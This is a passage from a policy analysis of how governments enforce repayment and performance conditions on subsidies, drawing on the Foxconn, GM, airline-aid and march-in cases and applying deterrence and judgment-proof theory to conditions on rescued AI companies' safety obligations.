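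Foxconn did neither on the planned scale. The Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC), the state agency that handles business subsidies, refused to pay credits under the original contract because Foxconn had not hired enough full-time employees, according to PBS Wisconsin's *How Much Smaller Is the New Contract Between Wisconsin and Foxconn*. The state had not yet paid any credits, so it did not need a clawback.

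In April 2021 the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation and Foxconn signed an amended contract worth up to $80 million over six years, 97% less than the original. Foxconn receives nothing for any year in which it has fewer than 80% of the agreed jobs. For 2020 it needed at least 481 full-time employees, which implies a target of about 600. It could earn at most $2.2 million for jobs that year.

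Foxconn later qualified under these lower targets. The company said it had more than 1,000 employees in Wisconsin and had invested over $1 billion there since 2018, according to WPR, the state's public radio network. Gordon Hintz, a Democratic state legislator, told WPR that the original plan was never going to happen and that the new contract "right sizes" expectations.

Wisconsin avoided paying billions for jobs that did not exist, but withholding credits could not recover what state and local governments had already spent on roads. It was also politically easier for Governor Tony Evers to be strict when he renegotiated the deal, because the administration of his predecessor, Scott Walker, had made it. A governor who had staked his own reputation on the factory would have had more reason to count jobs generously. The Democratic Governors Association promoted the new contract as the repair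 of Walker's failed deal.

Even a simple count of jobs left room for mistakes. In October 2021, the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau found that WEDC's written procedures for calculating one kind of credit did not match the new contract (*Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation*). After an earlier audit, WEDC had changed its procedures to count only wages for work done in Wisconsin. The auditors caught these problems because state law required them to check the program every year for five years, beginning in 2018.

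### How often states take money back

No reliable national count shows how often states enforce repayment clauses. The broadest study is *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers*, a 50-state review by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies and often criticizes them. The review, which followed up a December 2011 report, found that every state did at least a little to enforce its standards, but a tenth of the major programs did not require companies to report on jobs or other results. States with adequate monitoring often failed to act decisively when a company fell short.

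B12 Partners' blog post *Taking Back Wasted Tax Breaks* repeats more detailed figures on state programs. Of 178 programs with penalties, only 21 published any record of enforcing them. Among the programs that required proof of job creation, 31% had no independent check on the companies' data. Enforcement was voluntary for 47% of the penalties. The post goes too far in concluding that states basically never enforced these, because an official who is free to waive a penalty may still impose it, and the lack of published records makes it hard to know whether officials did.

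Other evidence is also mixed. Peters (1993) found that clawbacks were fairly common in large Midwestern grant and loan programs, but that agencies ran them very differently. Tim Schram, who advises companies on incentives at the accounting firm BDO, told Law360 that states used to enforce clawbacks unevenly but no longer did, which he attributed partly to greater transparency. He works on many such deals, but he gave only his impression, without figures.

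States sometimes recover money they have already paid. When Dell closed a heavily subsidized assembly plant in North Carolina, officials used the clawback terms of several grants to recover $28 million, according to Good Jobs First. They also wanted back up to $6 million in tax credits from 2005 to 2007, but Dell denied that it had to return them. The plant had clearly closed, so the dispute was about which payments the repayment terms covered.

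North Carolina has since written some of these requirements into law. In its *Clawbacks* statute, the legislature found that a clawback works only if someone monitors the company, the company's performance is reported, and the state has a way to collect.

A full clawback can also be harsh. Mondaq's *Owens-Brockway, VWS, and the Problem of 100% Clawbacks* describes two cases in which a company stopped meeting its obligations near the end of a long agreement and the government demanded the entire incentive back. The article, written for businesses, calls this unfair. The Expansion Clawback can be just as harsh on a company that commits a breach in the ninth year.

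Many agencies have avoided the problem by paying only once the jobs exist. By 2013 this was the major trend, according to an adviser quoted in Area Development's *Economic Developers Working “Smarter” With Incentives*. He said it helped the state or city keep its cash flow neutral or positive.

### Production promises by carmakers and chipmakers

Starting in December 2008, the Treasury lent $62 billion to General Motors and Chrysler, which both went through bankruptcy the following year. The Treasury received 60.8% of the new GM and 9.85% of the new Chrysler. Both companies also promised to keep making cars in the United States, as described in GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2009). Chrysler could meet its promise either by manufacturing the equivalent of 40% of its US sales in the country or by keeping US production at 90% or more of its 2008 level.

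GM's promise was less strict. The U.S. Treasury's *Secured Credit Agreement* (2009) required GM to use its "commercially reasonable best efforts" to keep US manufacturing at 90% or more of the level in its business plan. If the plan had called for 2 million vehicles a year and GM had made only 1.5 million, it would have missed the 1.8 million target, but the Treasury would still have had to show that GM had not tried hard enough. If a serious change in GM's business had made the target uneconomic, the company only had to stay as close to the plan as good business judgment allowed.

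The agreement relied on court orders rather than repayment to enforce this promise. The Treasury could ask a court to order GM to comply and to appoint a monitor at GM's expense. GM accepted in advance that money would not make up for a breach and gave up its right to oppose such an order except on the merits.

This remedy had an advantage over a clawback because it did not depend on GM still owing anything. The promise lasted until the end of 2014 or until GM had repaid its loans, whichever came later, unless the Treasury recovered its entire investment sooner. GM paid off its last $6.7 billion of federal loans in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014). For about four years after that, the Treasury had no loan to call in but could still have gone to court.

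It is less clear that the Treasury was ready to do so. GM had to certify every quarter that it was following the rules on executive pay, private aircraft, expenses and hiring, but this certification did not cover the production promise. The Treasury could inspect GM's plants and books, but GAO found that the Treasury planned to oversee its investments in a "hands-off, commercial manner" and that many of the specialists who had arranged the loans had left. As GM's majority owner, the Treasury would also have borne most of the cost of an order that made the company less profitable.

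No public report appears to show that the Treasury enforced either company's promise, or whether the companies kept their promises. They may have kept them. GAO reported that both companies were making operating profits again by 2011, and growing companies would have found the targets easier to meet.

Japan has required a longer production commitment in return for its chip subsidies. To qualify for up to ¥476 billion in 2022, TSMC's joint venture in Kumamoto had to commit to at least ten years of continuous production there. The plant began mass production at the end of 2024, so the commitment will run well into the 2030s. It is too early to tell how Japan would respond if the company stopped production early.

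### Payroll support for airlines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Treasury paid airlines and their contractors $59 billion to keep people employed. *The Treasury's Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026) describes the terms. Recipients agreed not to lay off workers, put them on unpaid leave or cut their wages before certain dates, though they could still pay people to leave voluntarily. They also had to limit executive pay and temporarily stop dividends and share buybacks.

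Most of the money was a grant. A passenger airline owed the Treasury 30% of any support above $100 million. If its shares were publicly traded, it also gave the Treasury rights to buy shares initially worth 10% of that debt. A publicly traded airline that received $1.1 billion would owe $300 million and give the Treasury rights to buy about $30 million in shares. It could keep the remaining $800 million if it followed the terms.

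Whether layoffs could trigger repayment depended on when they took place. The Treasury calculated awards from 2019 payrolls. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that some aviation contractors told the Treasury about large layoffs before signing their agreements and still received the full amount, including money for jobs they had already cut. These contractors apparently had not broken the ban on layoffs, because they cut the jobs before signing.

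Companies could also still have federal money left when their promise not to lay off workers expired. After the subcommittee's report, lawmakers asked contractors not to lay off anyone else until they had spent their federal funds. FreightWaves' *House committee slams airline contractors for layoffs after COVID aid* reports that Swissport, Flying Food Fare and Gate Gourmet refused. A condition that lasted until each company had spent its award would have closed this gap.

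The Treasury was also slow to set up compliance monitoring. Congress approved the first round of grants in March 2020 to cover six months of payroll. According to GAO's *Commercial Aviation* (2024), the Treasury still had no finished monitoring plan three months after recipients' first quarterly reports were due. GAO confirmed in April 2021 that a plan was in place.

By September 2024 the Treasury had recovered nearly $150 million in improper payments, about 0.25% of what it had paid out. CBO attributes improper payments partly to unclear rules on executive pay and payroll taxes and to the Treasury's reliance on figures that companies certified themselves. CBO does not mention any recovery for forbidden layoffs.

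One small recovery was unusually easy because the Treasury still owed the recipient money and did not have to collect a debt. Air Wisconsin, a regional airline, received $2,390,721 too much because of errors in its payroll figures, according to Treasury OIG's *Audit of Air Carrier Worker Support Certifications* (2026). The Treasury deducted $2,746,628 from the airline's payment from the second round of support in July 2021.

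The airlines' promise not to lay off workers may have protected jobs, even though no layoff is known to have led to repayment. Air travel was still down by more than half at the end of 2020, but airline employment fell by only 17% that year, and CBO concludes that the support helped stabilize it. The promise was less successful at keeping airlines ready for passengers to return. GAO found that airlines later struggled to staff flights, partly because of early retirements and pauses in training, neither of which counted as a layoff.

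The same 2020 law led to a much larger repayment, though not because the borrower broke a condition. Yellow, a trucking company, borrowed $700 million and went bankrupt in 2023. After selling assets, it had repaid the loan with more than $151 million in interest by February 2024, but the Treasury's roughly 30% stake in the company became worthless.

### March-in rights over federally funded inventions

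Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies can keep the patents on inventions they make with federal research money. In return, the agency that funded the work has "march-in rights", which let it require the patent owner to license the invention to someone else, or grant the license itself if the owner refuses. The owner then loses exclusive control of the invention but does not repay the research money.

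GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) lists four grounds for doing this:

- The owner is not taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use.
- The owner is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
- The owner is not meeting public-use requirements in federal regulations.
- The owner or its licensee has not met the requirements for manufacturing in the United States.

GAO found that agencies had received about a dozen requests to march in and had declined them all. Most were about the price of drugs or other medical products. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost up to $178,000 a year without insurance. Petitioners argued that at this price the drug was not available on "reasonable terms", which is part of the Act's definition of practical use. In March 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services replied that the drug was widely available.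 It also doubted that marching in would lower the price, given how long the proceedings would take and how little time the patents had left.

The grounds for acting are vague. An agency must also prove that its money led to the invention, which can be hard because some patents omit or misstate their federal funding. In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed guidance that would let agencies consider a product's price. About 91% of the 51,762 public comments supported it. Two years later the agencies still had not agreed on a final version, and officials had no timeline for one.

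Some people GAO interviewed thought the rights were valuable anyway, because they give the government leverage to get inventions into use. If a patent owner sped up its work to avoid a dispute, there would be no case to count. But agencies have never tested the power in court, so neither they nor patent owners know how far it reaches. Agencies have also refused to use it for more than 40 years, so owners have little reason to expect that they will.

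In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote to Harvard that it had breached its obligations on federally funded research and that his department planned to march in on its patents, as reported in IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025). The letter accused Harvard of failing to disclose inventions on time, to favor American industry and to take effective steps to put inventions to use, according to the American Institute of Physics.

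The threat did not follow the required procedure. According to JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?*, an agency must first tell the patent owner in writing that it is considering using its march-in rights and try to settle the matter informally. A formal notice must then give the facts of the case and the field in which others would use the invention. Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited*, a law firm's analysis, adds that only the agency that funded an invention can begin the process, and that none appeared to have done so. The firm thought the letter might be meant to create public pressure or signal stricter enforcement. GAO reported in February 2026 that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights.

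The Harvard letter points to a risk besides neglect. When officials have rarely or never used a power and suddenly threaten to use it, the target has no normal practice to judge the threat by, so it cannot easily tell whether it has done something unusually bad or has fallen out of favor.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases on four features that could affect enforcement. It leaves out Japan because the commitment there is too recent to have a result.

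| Case | Is the trigger a number? | Does payment follow performance? | Is enforcement automatic? | Did the enforcer also make the deal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | Yes, a number of jobs | Yes | Partly, since officials must verify the jobs | Same agency, but a new governor | State refused credits under the original contract |
| Dell | Partly; the plant closed | Not for the recovered grants | No | Unclear | $28 million recovered, up to $6 million disputed |
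| GM and Chrysler | Yes, but GM promised only best efforts | No | No | Yes | No known enforcement |
| Airlines | In effect, no forced layoffs | No | No | Yes | Nearly $150 million recovered, none known to be for layoffs |
| March-in rights | No | No | No | Yes, the agency that funded the research | Never exercised as of February 2026 |

The cases most strongly support paying after performance, probably because the government then keeps its money if officials do nothing. Foxconn's contract, like CHIPS milestone payments, required the company to submit proof before it was paid, so Foxconn would have received no credits if Wisconsin's officials had never opened its file. An airline, however, kept its grant if the Treasury never looked into its layoffs. The recovery from Air Wisconsin fits this explanation, because the Treasury acted while it still had a payment to reduce.

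A numerical trigger seems to help but is not enough. Foxconn could not easily dispute that it had 481 employees, while a drug company can argue at length about what "reasonable terms" means. But Chrysler's promise was also numerical and the airlines' was nearly as definite, and in both programs the Treasury would still have had to investigate and then decide to act.

The cases provide less evidence about automatic enforcement, because enforcement was not fully automatic in any of them. They also provide only weak evidence about officials who enforce their own deals. Wisconsin became stricter under a new governor, which fits the idea that people are reluctant to declare their own project a failure. But North Carolina's governor, a strong supporter of incentives, still demanded that Dell return "every red cent". A politician who wants to keep offering subsidies may need to show voters that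 companies cannot simply keep the money.

Five cases are too few to separate these effects. Foxconn's contract set a clear number and paid afterwards, and a new governor was in charge, so any of the three could explain the result. The cases are also prominent, and states that quietly waive small repayments rarely make the news. As with the guardrails, a lack of enforcement may mean that companies kept their promises. The Good Jobs First study is less prone to selective examples, but it is well over a decade old and describes how programs were run, not what share of breaches led to repayment. The shift towards later payment suggests that many agencies reached a similar conclusion from experience, though they may also have wanted to hold the money longer.

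In these respects, the Expansion Clawback is closer to the auto loans than to Foxconn's contract. It has a numerical trigger, but the government pays companies before they have met most of their obligations, enforcement is not automatic, and the department that enforces the clawback also made the awards. The Technology Clawback has no numerical trigger.

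## When the threat of repayment deters, and why a rescue weakens it

A repayment clause gives a company a reason to keep its promise if breaking it would cost the company more than it would gain. That cost depends on the company's finances as well as on the contract. Under identical clauses, a solvent chipmaker might have ten times as much to lose as a rescued AI company.

### The compliance condition

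Assume that a company cares only about money and treats a 40% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $4 billion. It complies when:

G < d × e × min(R, A) + L

- G is what the company gains from the breach, such as the revenue from releasing a model early without a required test.
- d is the chance that the government detects the breach.
- e is the chance that the government enforces repayment once it has detected the breach.
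- R is the sum the company would owe.
- A is the most it could pay at that point from cash, asset sales or new investment, and min(R, A) is the smaller of R and A.
- L is whatever else the company expects to lose, such as customers who leave when they hear of the breach.

If a $10 billion award is repayable in full, with d at 0.8, e at 0.5 and L at zero for now, a solvent company that breaches expects to repay 0.8 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $4 billion. It therefore complies unless the breach would earn it more than that. A company that can pay only $1 billion expects to repay 0.8 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $400 million. A breach worth $500 million would be profitable on average only for the company that is short of money. The values of d and e are illustrative, because there are no guardrail cases from which to estimate them.

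The amount owed also depends on when interest starts, which under the Department of Commerce's rule for the guardrails is only at the final notice. Suppose the company received $2 billion of its award six years before that notice and the rest shortly before it. At 4% simple interest, holding the $2 billion was worth $480 million (about $531 million if compounded yearly). The company keeps this benefit whether or not it complies, so it does not add to G. But if interest ran from the date of payment, the company would owe $10.48 billion after a breach instead of $10 billion.

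| When interest starts | Expected repayment, solvent company | Expected repayment, company able to pay $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| At the final notice | $4 billion | $400 million |
| When the company receives the money | $4.19 billion | $400 million |

Charging interest from the start would therefore make the clause a slightly stronger deterrent for a solvent company, but would add no deterrence for one that already owes more than it can pay.

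The free use of the money matters more when the company decides whether to sign. A company that planned to break the terms from the start would still be $480 million ahead after repaying everything. A struggling company would be further ahead, because a private lender would have charged it much more than 4%. At 12%, using the money for the same six years would be worth $1.44 billion.

Other losses can outweigh the repayment when a company has little money. If news of a breach would cost it $1 billion in business, and the news gets out whenever the government detects the breach, L is 0.8 × $1 billion = $800 million, twice the weaker company's expected repayment. But shareholders whose stake is almost worthless have little to lose from a damaged reputation, so L may shrink in a rescue too.

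### Why a larger penalty cannot make up for weak detection

The economist Gary Becker worked out how the size of a penalty and the chance of receiving it fit together. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offense as an ordinary economic choice, which a person makes if it promises more than other uses of the same time and resources. He wrote the expected value of an offense as:

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

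Here p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment in money terms, Y is the income from the offense, and U measures how much the offender values a given income. In the compliance condition, d × e corresponds to p, and min(R, A) corresponds to f.

If offenders are neutral about risk, only the chance of conviction multiplied by the fine matters. A government could halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and deter just as many people while spending less on police and courts. At the limit, the cheapest policy would be to convict almost nobody and impose enormous fines on the few who are convicted. Trading a lower chance of conviction for a larger fine deters offenders who dislike risk even more, but those who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the fine. Becker cited studies of seven major crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction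 usually had the larger effect. Those studies were about individual criminals in the 1960s, so they are weak evidence about companies.

A clawback leaves little room for this substitution because the government can take back only what it paid. Suppose d falls from 0.8 to 0.2, which is plausible for safety breaches that leave no visible trace. To keep the expected repayment at $4 billion, the government would need a penalty of $40 billion. A clawback is capped at $10 billion, so the expected repayment falls to $1 billion. A fine could exceed the award and, against a solvent company, make up some of the difference.

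If a rescued AI company can pay only $1 billion, doubling the award or adding a fine leaves its expected repayment unchanged, but doubling the chance of detection from 0.4 to 0.8 raises it from $200 million to $400 million. A government that rescues a developer would therefore gain more from inspectors with access to the company's records than from a harsher repayment clause.

### Companies that cannot pay

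Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders it to pay. The standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost only $30,000. The same applies to an electric company with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. The company may build a plant that it should not build, and then may spend too little on safety.

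An AI company with little money left could go wrong in the same two ways. It might train or release a model that a company with more to lose would hold back, and it might skimp on testing the models it does release. A small improvement in its finances would not help much, because in Shavell's model a party that is liable for every accident takes no care at all if its assets are below a certain level, and takes more care only as they rise above it.

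The problem is less severe if a party escapes liability by taking proper care. Suppose a safety test costs $300 million and reduces the chance of a serious accident from 10% to 5%. Assume that the government detects and enforces every breach, and compare three contracts for a $10 billion award:

- The company must repay if an accident happens, whatever precautions it took. The test lowers a solvent company's expected repayment by $500 million, so the company runs it. For a company that can pay only $4 billion, the test saves $200 million, so the company skips it.
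- The company must repay only if an accident happens and it had skipped the test. A company with $4 billion that skips the test now faces a 10% chance of losing everything, an expected cost of $400 million, so it runs the test. A company with $1 billion faces an expected cost of only $100 million and still skips it.
- The company must repay for skipping the test, even if no accident follows. A company with $1 billion would lose all of it, so it runs the test. It would do so even if d × e were only 0.4, because the expected loss of $400 million would exceed the cost of the test.

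A contract with a weak company should therefore tie repayment to a specific act the company controls, not to the harm that might follow. The CHIPS guardrails already work this way, because the government does not have to show that a new plant in China damaged national security to demand repayment.

These results may not all apply to companies. Shavell (2005), in a later model, analyzed individuals and expected many, but not all, of his conclusions to carry over to firms. In a firm, managers choose whether to run the test, and they may care more about their jobs and reputations than about the company's remaining assets. Shavell also notes that fear of prison can influence people who have no money at stake, although criminal penalties are costly for society to impose.

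A company's inability to pay may also be temporary. An AI company that cannot raise money in a market crash might be worth tens of billions of dollars three years later. A would then rise, and a repayment clause with a long enough term would deter again. The clause deters least just after the rescue, when a company short of cash is most tempted to cut spending on safety.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that the failure to catch an offender and the offender's inability to pay, often treated as one problem, should be separated. The distinction matters because a larger penalty can make up for a low chance of being caught only if the company can pay it.

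### Companies that expect forgiveness

Even a company with money may doubt that the government will insist on repayment. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied loss-making firms under socialism, which kept spending because they expected the state to cover the difference. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) defines a firm's budget constraint as "soft" when another institution, typically the state, will pay for its excess spending. The state can do this through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The more likely the firm thinks such help is, the softer the constraint and the less the firm responds to prices.

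In this theory, deterrence depends on what the company expects, so e in the compliance condition should be the company's own estimate of the chance of enforcement. If that estimate is 0.1 instead of 0.5, and d is still 0.8, the expected repayment on the $10 billion award falls from $4 billion to $800 million for a solvent company, and from $400 million to $80 million for a company that can pay only $1 billion.

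A rescue is likely to lower that estimate. The government has just shown that it would rather spend billions than let the company fail, so a threat to demand a repayment that would bankrupt the company is hard to believe. Officials want the company to fear repayment so that it avoids a breach, but once a breach happens, they still have the same reasons to keep the company alive as they had before the rescue. If they collected $1 billion and the company then ran out of cash, they might have to replace the money, leaving the company no worse off overall.

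Rescuing one AI company, or renegotiating one award such as Intel's, need not persuade the whole industry that repayment terms won't be enforced. In *Soft budget constraint*, a later survey of the idea, Kornai holds that single bailouts do not by themselves create a soft budget constraint, although he also rejects the view that the problem is confined to socialist firms. A government can also save a company's operations while letting the shareholders lose their stake and replacing the managers, so that the people who chose the breach bear the consequences. But this threat is available mainly in the first rescue, because if the government becomes the main shareholder, as it did at General Motors, a later penalty falls largely on the government itself.

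### What bankruptcy does to the government's claim

If a company fails before it repays, the government becomes one of its creditors. Outside bankruptcy court, its position is strong because the U.S. Code's *Priority of Government claims* requires that the United States be paid first when, for example, an insolvent debtor voluntarily hands over its property for the benefit of its creditors. This priority covers every kind of federal claim, according to the Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 206 Priority*.

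But the priority does not apply in a case under title 11, the Bankruptcy Code, which a large American company would normally use. Lenders with collateral are paid first from that collateral. Certain other claims come next, including some wages and taxes, and ordinary creditors share what remains. The government would normally be an ordinary creditor for a contractual debt unless it had taken collateral. Repayment of the chip tax credit may be better protected than repayment of an award, because the government recovers the credit as a tax.

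Suppose a failed AI company has assets worth $6 billion and owes $5 billion to lenders whose collateral fully covers their loans. That leaves $1 billion for everyone else, ignoring legal costs and priority claims. If suppliers and bondholders are owed $10 billion and the government claims another $10 billion under a clawback, each group gets $500 million, or five cents on the dollar. Without the clawback, the suppliers and bondholders would have received the full $1 billion, so the government's claim costs them $500 million. The shareholders, who benefited from the breach, lose nothing to the clawback because they would have received nothing anyway.

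The other creditors could anticipate this. A bank that knows about the clause might refuse to lend unless the company proves every quarter that it is meeting its safety obligations, which would give the government an unpaid monitor. The bank might also charge more or lend elsewhere, which would do the most harm to a company already in trouble.

Bankruptcy also delays collection, because an "automatic stay" halts most actions against a company as soon as it files. In *In Re Harry Javens and Joyce Javens*, a 1997 case, a federal appeals court confirmed that the stay binds governments as well as private creditors. The stay has an exception for a government's "police and regulatory power". Gatti (2024) explains that courts generally let an action continue if it carries out public policy but stop it if it advances the government's financial ("pecuniary") interest.

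A demand for repayment under a contract looks more like a financial interest. The government could reply that a safety clause protects the public and that repayment only enforces it. Even if a court agreed, the exception in the U.S. Code does not cover enforcing a money judgment. The Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 55 Bankruptcy and Government Regulator Part II* lists cases that show what the exception allows. One court let the National Labor Relations Board pursue an employer until it had a money judgment, but the board then had to take the judgment back to the bankruptcy court. Another let the Labor Department establish how much a company owed in back wages and seek to bar it from government contracts. A court refused to exempt the labor board from the stay when the board tried to secure a bankrupt company's money before judgment.

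Legislative notes in the U.S. Code describe a narrow exception meant to protect public health and safety, not the government's financial interest in a debtor's property. By analogy, an agency might be able to prove that a bankrupt AI company had skipped a required test and establish how much it owed, but the agency would have to wait for payment with the other creditors. An order to stop releasing untested models would fit the exception much better, if some law allowed an agency to issue one.

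### Why officials may not demand everything

So far e has been fixed, but it probably falls as the sum owed rises, because officials may leave a case open when full repayment seems too harsh. Suppose that, after detecting a breach by a solvent company, officials would demand repayment in 5% of cases if the contract required the full $10 billion, but in 60% of cases if it allowed them to demand $2 billion. With d at 0.8, the expected repayment is $400 million under the first contract and $960 million under the second.

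Experience with grants to state and local governments fits this pattern. Federal agencies can cut off funds when a grantee breaks the terms, but they rarely do. Pasachoff (2014), in *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*, reviews four explanations that scholars have offered:

- A cut-off hurts the people whom the grant was meant to help.
- It interferes with the independence of the states.
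- Grant offices exist to hand out money and have little motive or capacity to take it away.
- Political relations between agencies, Congress, the White House and the states make a cut-off hard to carry out.

These concerns, except the one about the states' independence, could also apply to a rescued AI company. A demand for full repayment would hurt its employees, customers and suppliers, force the office that arranged the rescue to admit that the rescue was failing, and draw objections from the company's supporters in Congress.

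Pasachoff thinks these arguments are overstated and that agencies should threaten cut-offs more often. A credible threat can make a grantee comply and show other grantees that the agency is serious. Some officials see enforcement as part of their professional duty, and others would welcome the bargaining power. Her main example is the desegregation of Southern schools in the late 1960s, when the threat of losing federal money, and occasionally its loss, played a significant part.

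The same reply can be made for all-or-nothing clawbacks. A solvent company that sees a 5% chance of a $10 billion demand should accept any settlement that costs it less than $500 million, and a costlier one if it dislikes risk. Officials could then obtain a smaller payment, an outside monitor or a delayed release without making the full demand. The Expansion Clawback allows this kind of bargain through mitigation agreements. The safety benefit of a monitor might also far exceed its cost to the company, so both sides could prefer it to a payment.

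But if the company becomes convinced that officials will never demand the full sum, it has no financial reason to settle. The school example is also better evidence for withholding future money than for recovering money already spent. School districts expected more federal funds each year and could keep them by complying, whereas a rescued company may have received all of its money on the first day. The warning to others would also be weaker, because thousands of school districts received federal funds, while only a handful of AI companies are ever likely to need a rescue.

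Demanding more than $1 billion from a company that can pay only $1 billion doesn't increase the expected repayment and may make officials more reluctant to act. If the contract limited repayment for a particular breach to $1 billion, and this raised e, the chance of enforcement, from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected repayment would rise from $400 million to 0.8 × 0.9 × $1 billion = $720 million. For a solvent company, the same limit would be a mistake because it would cut the expected repayment from $4 billion to $720 million. The limit would increase the expected repayment from a solvent company only if the chance of enforcing full repayment were below 9%.

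### Remedies that do not depend on later solvency

The government could instead arrange the rescue to avoid relying on whatever money the company has left. But many of these arrangements hold back cash or tie up assets, and a company that needs rescue is short of both. The table compares some versions of a $10 billion rescue. It assumes that the company breaches the terms soon after the first payment, the government enforces its rights in full, and the company can pay $1 billion from unpledged assets.

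| Arrangement | Cash for the company at once | Most the government could keep or recover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clawback | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Five yearly payments of $2 billion | $2 billion | $9 billion |
| $2 billion of the total in escrow | $8 billion | $3 billion |
| Collateral worth $3 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Parent guarantee for $5 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion |
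| Graduated repayment, starting at 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion |

Paying in stages gives the government the most control, but the company has to find the other $8 billion elsewhere in the meantime. Borrowing it at 12% simple interest until each payment arrived would cost $2.4 billion, and a company that needed rescuing probably could not borrow it at all. The payments would also have to continue as long as the safety obligations, or the government would have nothing left to withhold.

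With escrow, a neutral third party holds some of the money and releases it once the company has met the conditions. This protects the company if the agency stops payments for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct, as happened to at least one recipient of CHIPS research money. But the company can't use money in escrow to pay this month's bills. If it needs $10 billion at once, the government has to commit $12 billion to keep $2 billion in escrow.

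Collateral lets the company have all the cash immediately. The government takes a legal claim on particular assets, such as AI chips or a data center, and in bankruptcy it is paid first from their value, though the automatic stay can delay it from seizing them. The company can't then offer the same assets to a private lender, and it may already have pledged its best ones. AI chips also lose value as newer models appear, so collateral worth $3 billion at signing may be worth much less by the time of a breach. A model's weights would be awkward collateral because selling them to the highest bidder would create the security risk the government wanted to prevent.

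A parent guarantee makes a richer company liable for the debt. Shavell favors extending liability to another party when that party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A parent could order its subsidiary to run the safety tests. But a subsidiary with a rich and willing parent would seldom need public money, and an independent developer may have large investors without having a parent. Those investors could demand more shares or control in return for a guarantee, and negotiating the terms could take weeks that the company doesn't have.

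An insurer could guarantee the promise instead, but the company would have to pay the premium while it was short of cash. Shavell, in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful if they can't. An insurer could check whether a company had hired an outside tester, but would find it harder to judge whether the company had taken the results seriously. Shavell also warns that financial requirements can exclude parties with few assets from an activity. In a rescue, they could exclude the companies the government was trying to save.

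Graduated repayment costs the company least at the start, since it receives the full award and pledges nothing. The contract might set repayment at 1% of the award for a late incident report, 10% for a missed test and 100% for deliberately hiding a dangerous result. On a $10 billion award, the 1% and 10% repayments come to $100 million and $1 billion, which the company in the table could still pay. The threat still depends partly on solvency, because a company with no money can't pay even the smallest amount. If releasing a model without the test would earn $2 billion, a company might also treat the $1 billion repayment as a fee, so repayments would need to rise for repeated breaches.

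How much cash the government can hold back depends on what the rescue is for. A company needs money for debts due this month right away, but the government can wait to fund data centers planned for next year. If $4 billion of a $10 billion rescue goes to urgent debts and $6 billion to later construction, the government can pay the $6 billion in stages and withhold whatever remains after a breach. For the $4 billion, it would need collateral or a right to a court order like the one in the General Motors loan agreement.

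## Which AI safety obligations could trigger repayment

The most obvious trigger in the chip rule is a new factory in China. Few duties a government might place on an AI developer leave such plain evidence. Some could still trigger repayment, although several would need an outside auditor with access to the company's records.

### What makes a trigger workable

The Department of Commerce gave the expansion ban five features that would also help in an AI contract:

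- The required agreement records a baseline, so a later dispute is about how far one plant has grown since a known date.
- A breach takes a visible act. A company has to add a building, a cleanroom or a production line, and cannot drift over the limit by running its old machines harder.
- The company gives notice before it acts, while it can still drop the plan cheaply.
- A senior officer certifies the notice and commits a crime by knowingly lying in it. This threat still works when the company has no money to repay.
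- The ban leaves room for ordinary business, so the company does not risk its award by maintaining a plant or replacing worn-out machines.

A trigger doesn't need all five features. The ban on sharing technology works without advance notice or a visible act, but a review has to begin with a tip or an official's suspicion.

### Six duties compared

The table applies these features to six duties that a contract might contain.

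| Duty | Baseline at signing | Visible act | Notice before the act | Certifying officer | Ordinary-business exceptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licensing of model weights to foreign entities of concern | List of existing licenses | Usually a contract and a transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Notice before training above a compute threshold | Largest past run | A long run on many chips | This is the duty | Yes | Yes | Passes |
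| Outside testing before release | List of models in use | The release, but not the quality of the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes with an auditor |
| Incident reports within a fixed time | Definition of an incident | No | Impossible | Yes, at intervals | Yes | Passes with an auditor |
| Weight-security standard | List of controls | Rarely | Only for planned changes | Yes | Yes | Passes with an auditor |
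| Limit on how often a model misbehaves | Only for one set of tests | No | No | Not with confidence | Hard to write | Fails |

The ban on licensing weights is the closest to the chip rule, which already defines a foreign entity of concern and a technology license. The contract could list the developer's existing licenses and exempt hosted access, in which a customer uses a model on the developer's servers and never receives the weights. Developers that publish their weights for anyone to download are harder to handle, because Chinese companies can download the weights too. The chip rule offers no clear precedent, since it exempts patent licenses because patents are public but does not exempt joint research based on public information. An AI contract would have to state whether the ban covers published weights, because some developers' ability to stay in business depends on the answer. A secret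 transfer would be as hard to detect as forbidden chip research, so this duty passes mainly because both sides can tell what it forbids.

A requirement to give notice before a large training run is easier to check. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed in practice, they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second in total and need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach the threshold. No company would do this by accident, and if it rents the chips, its supplier also has records of the run.

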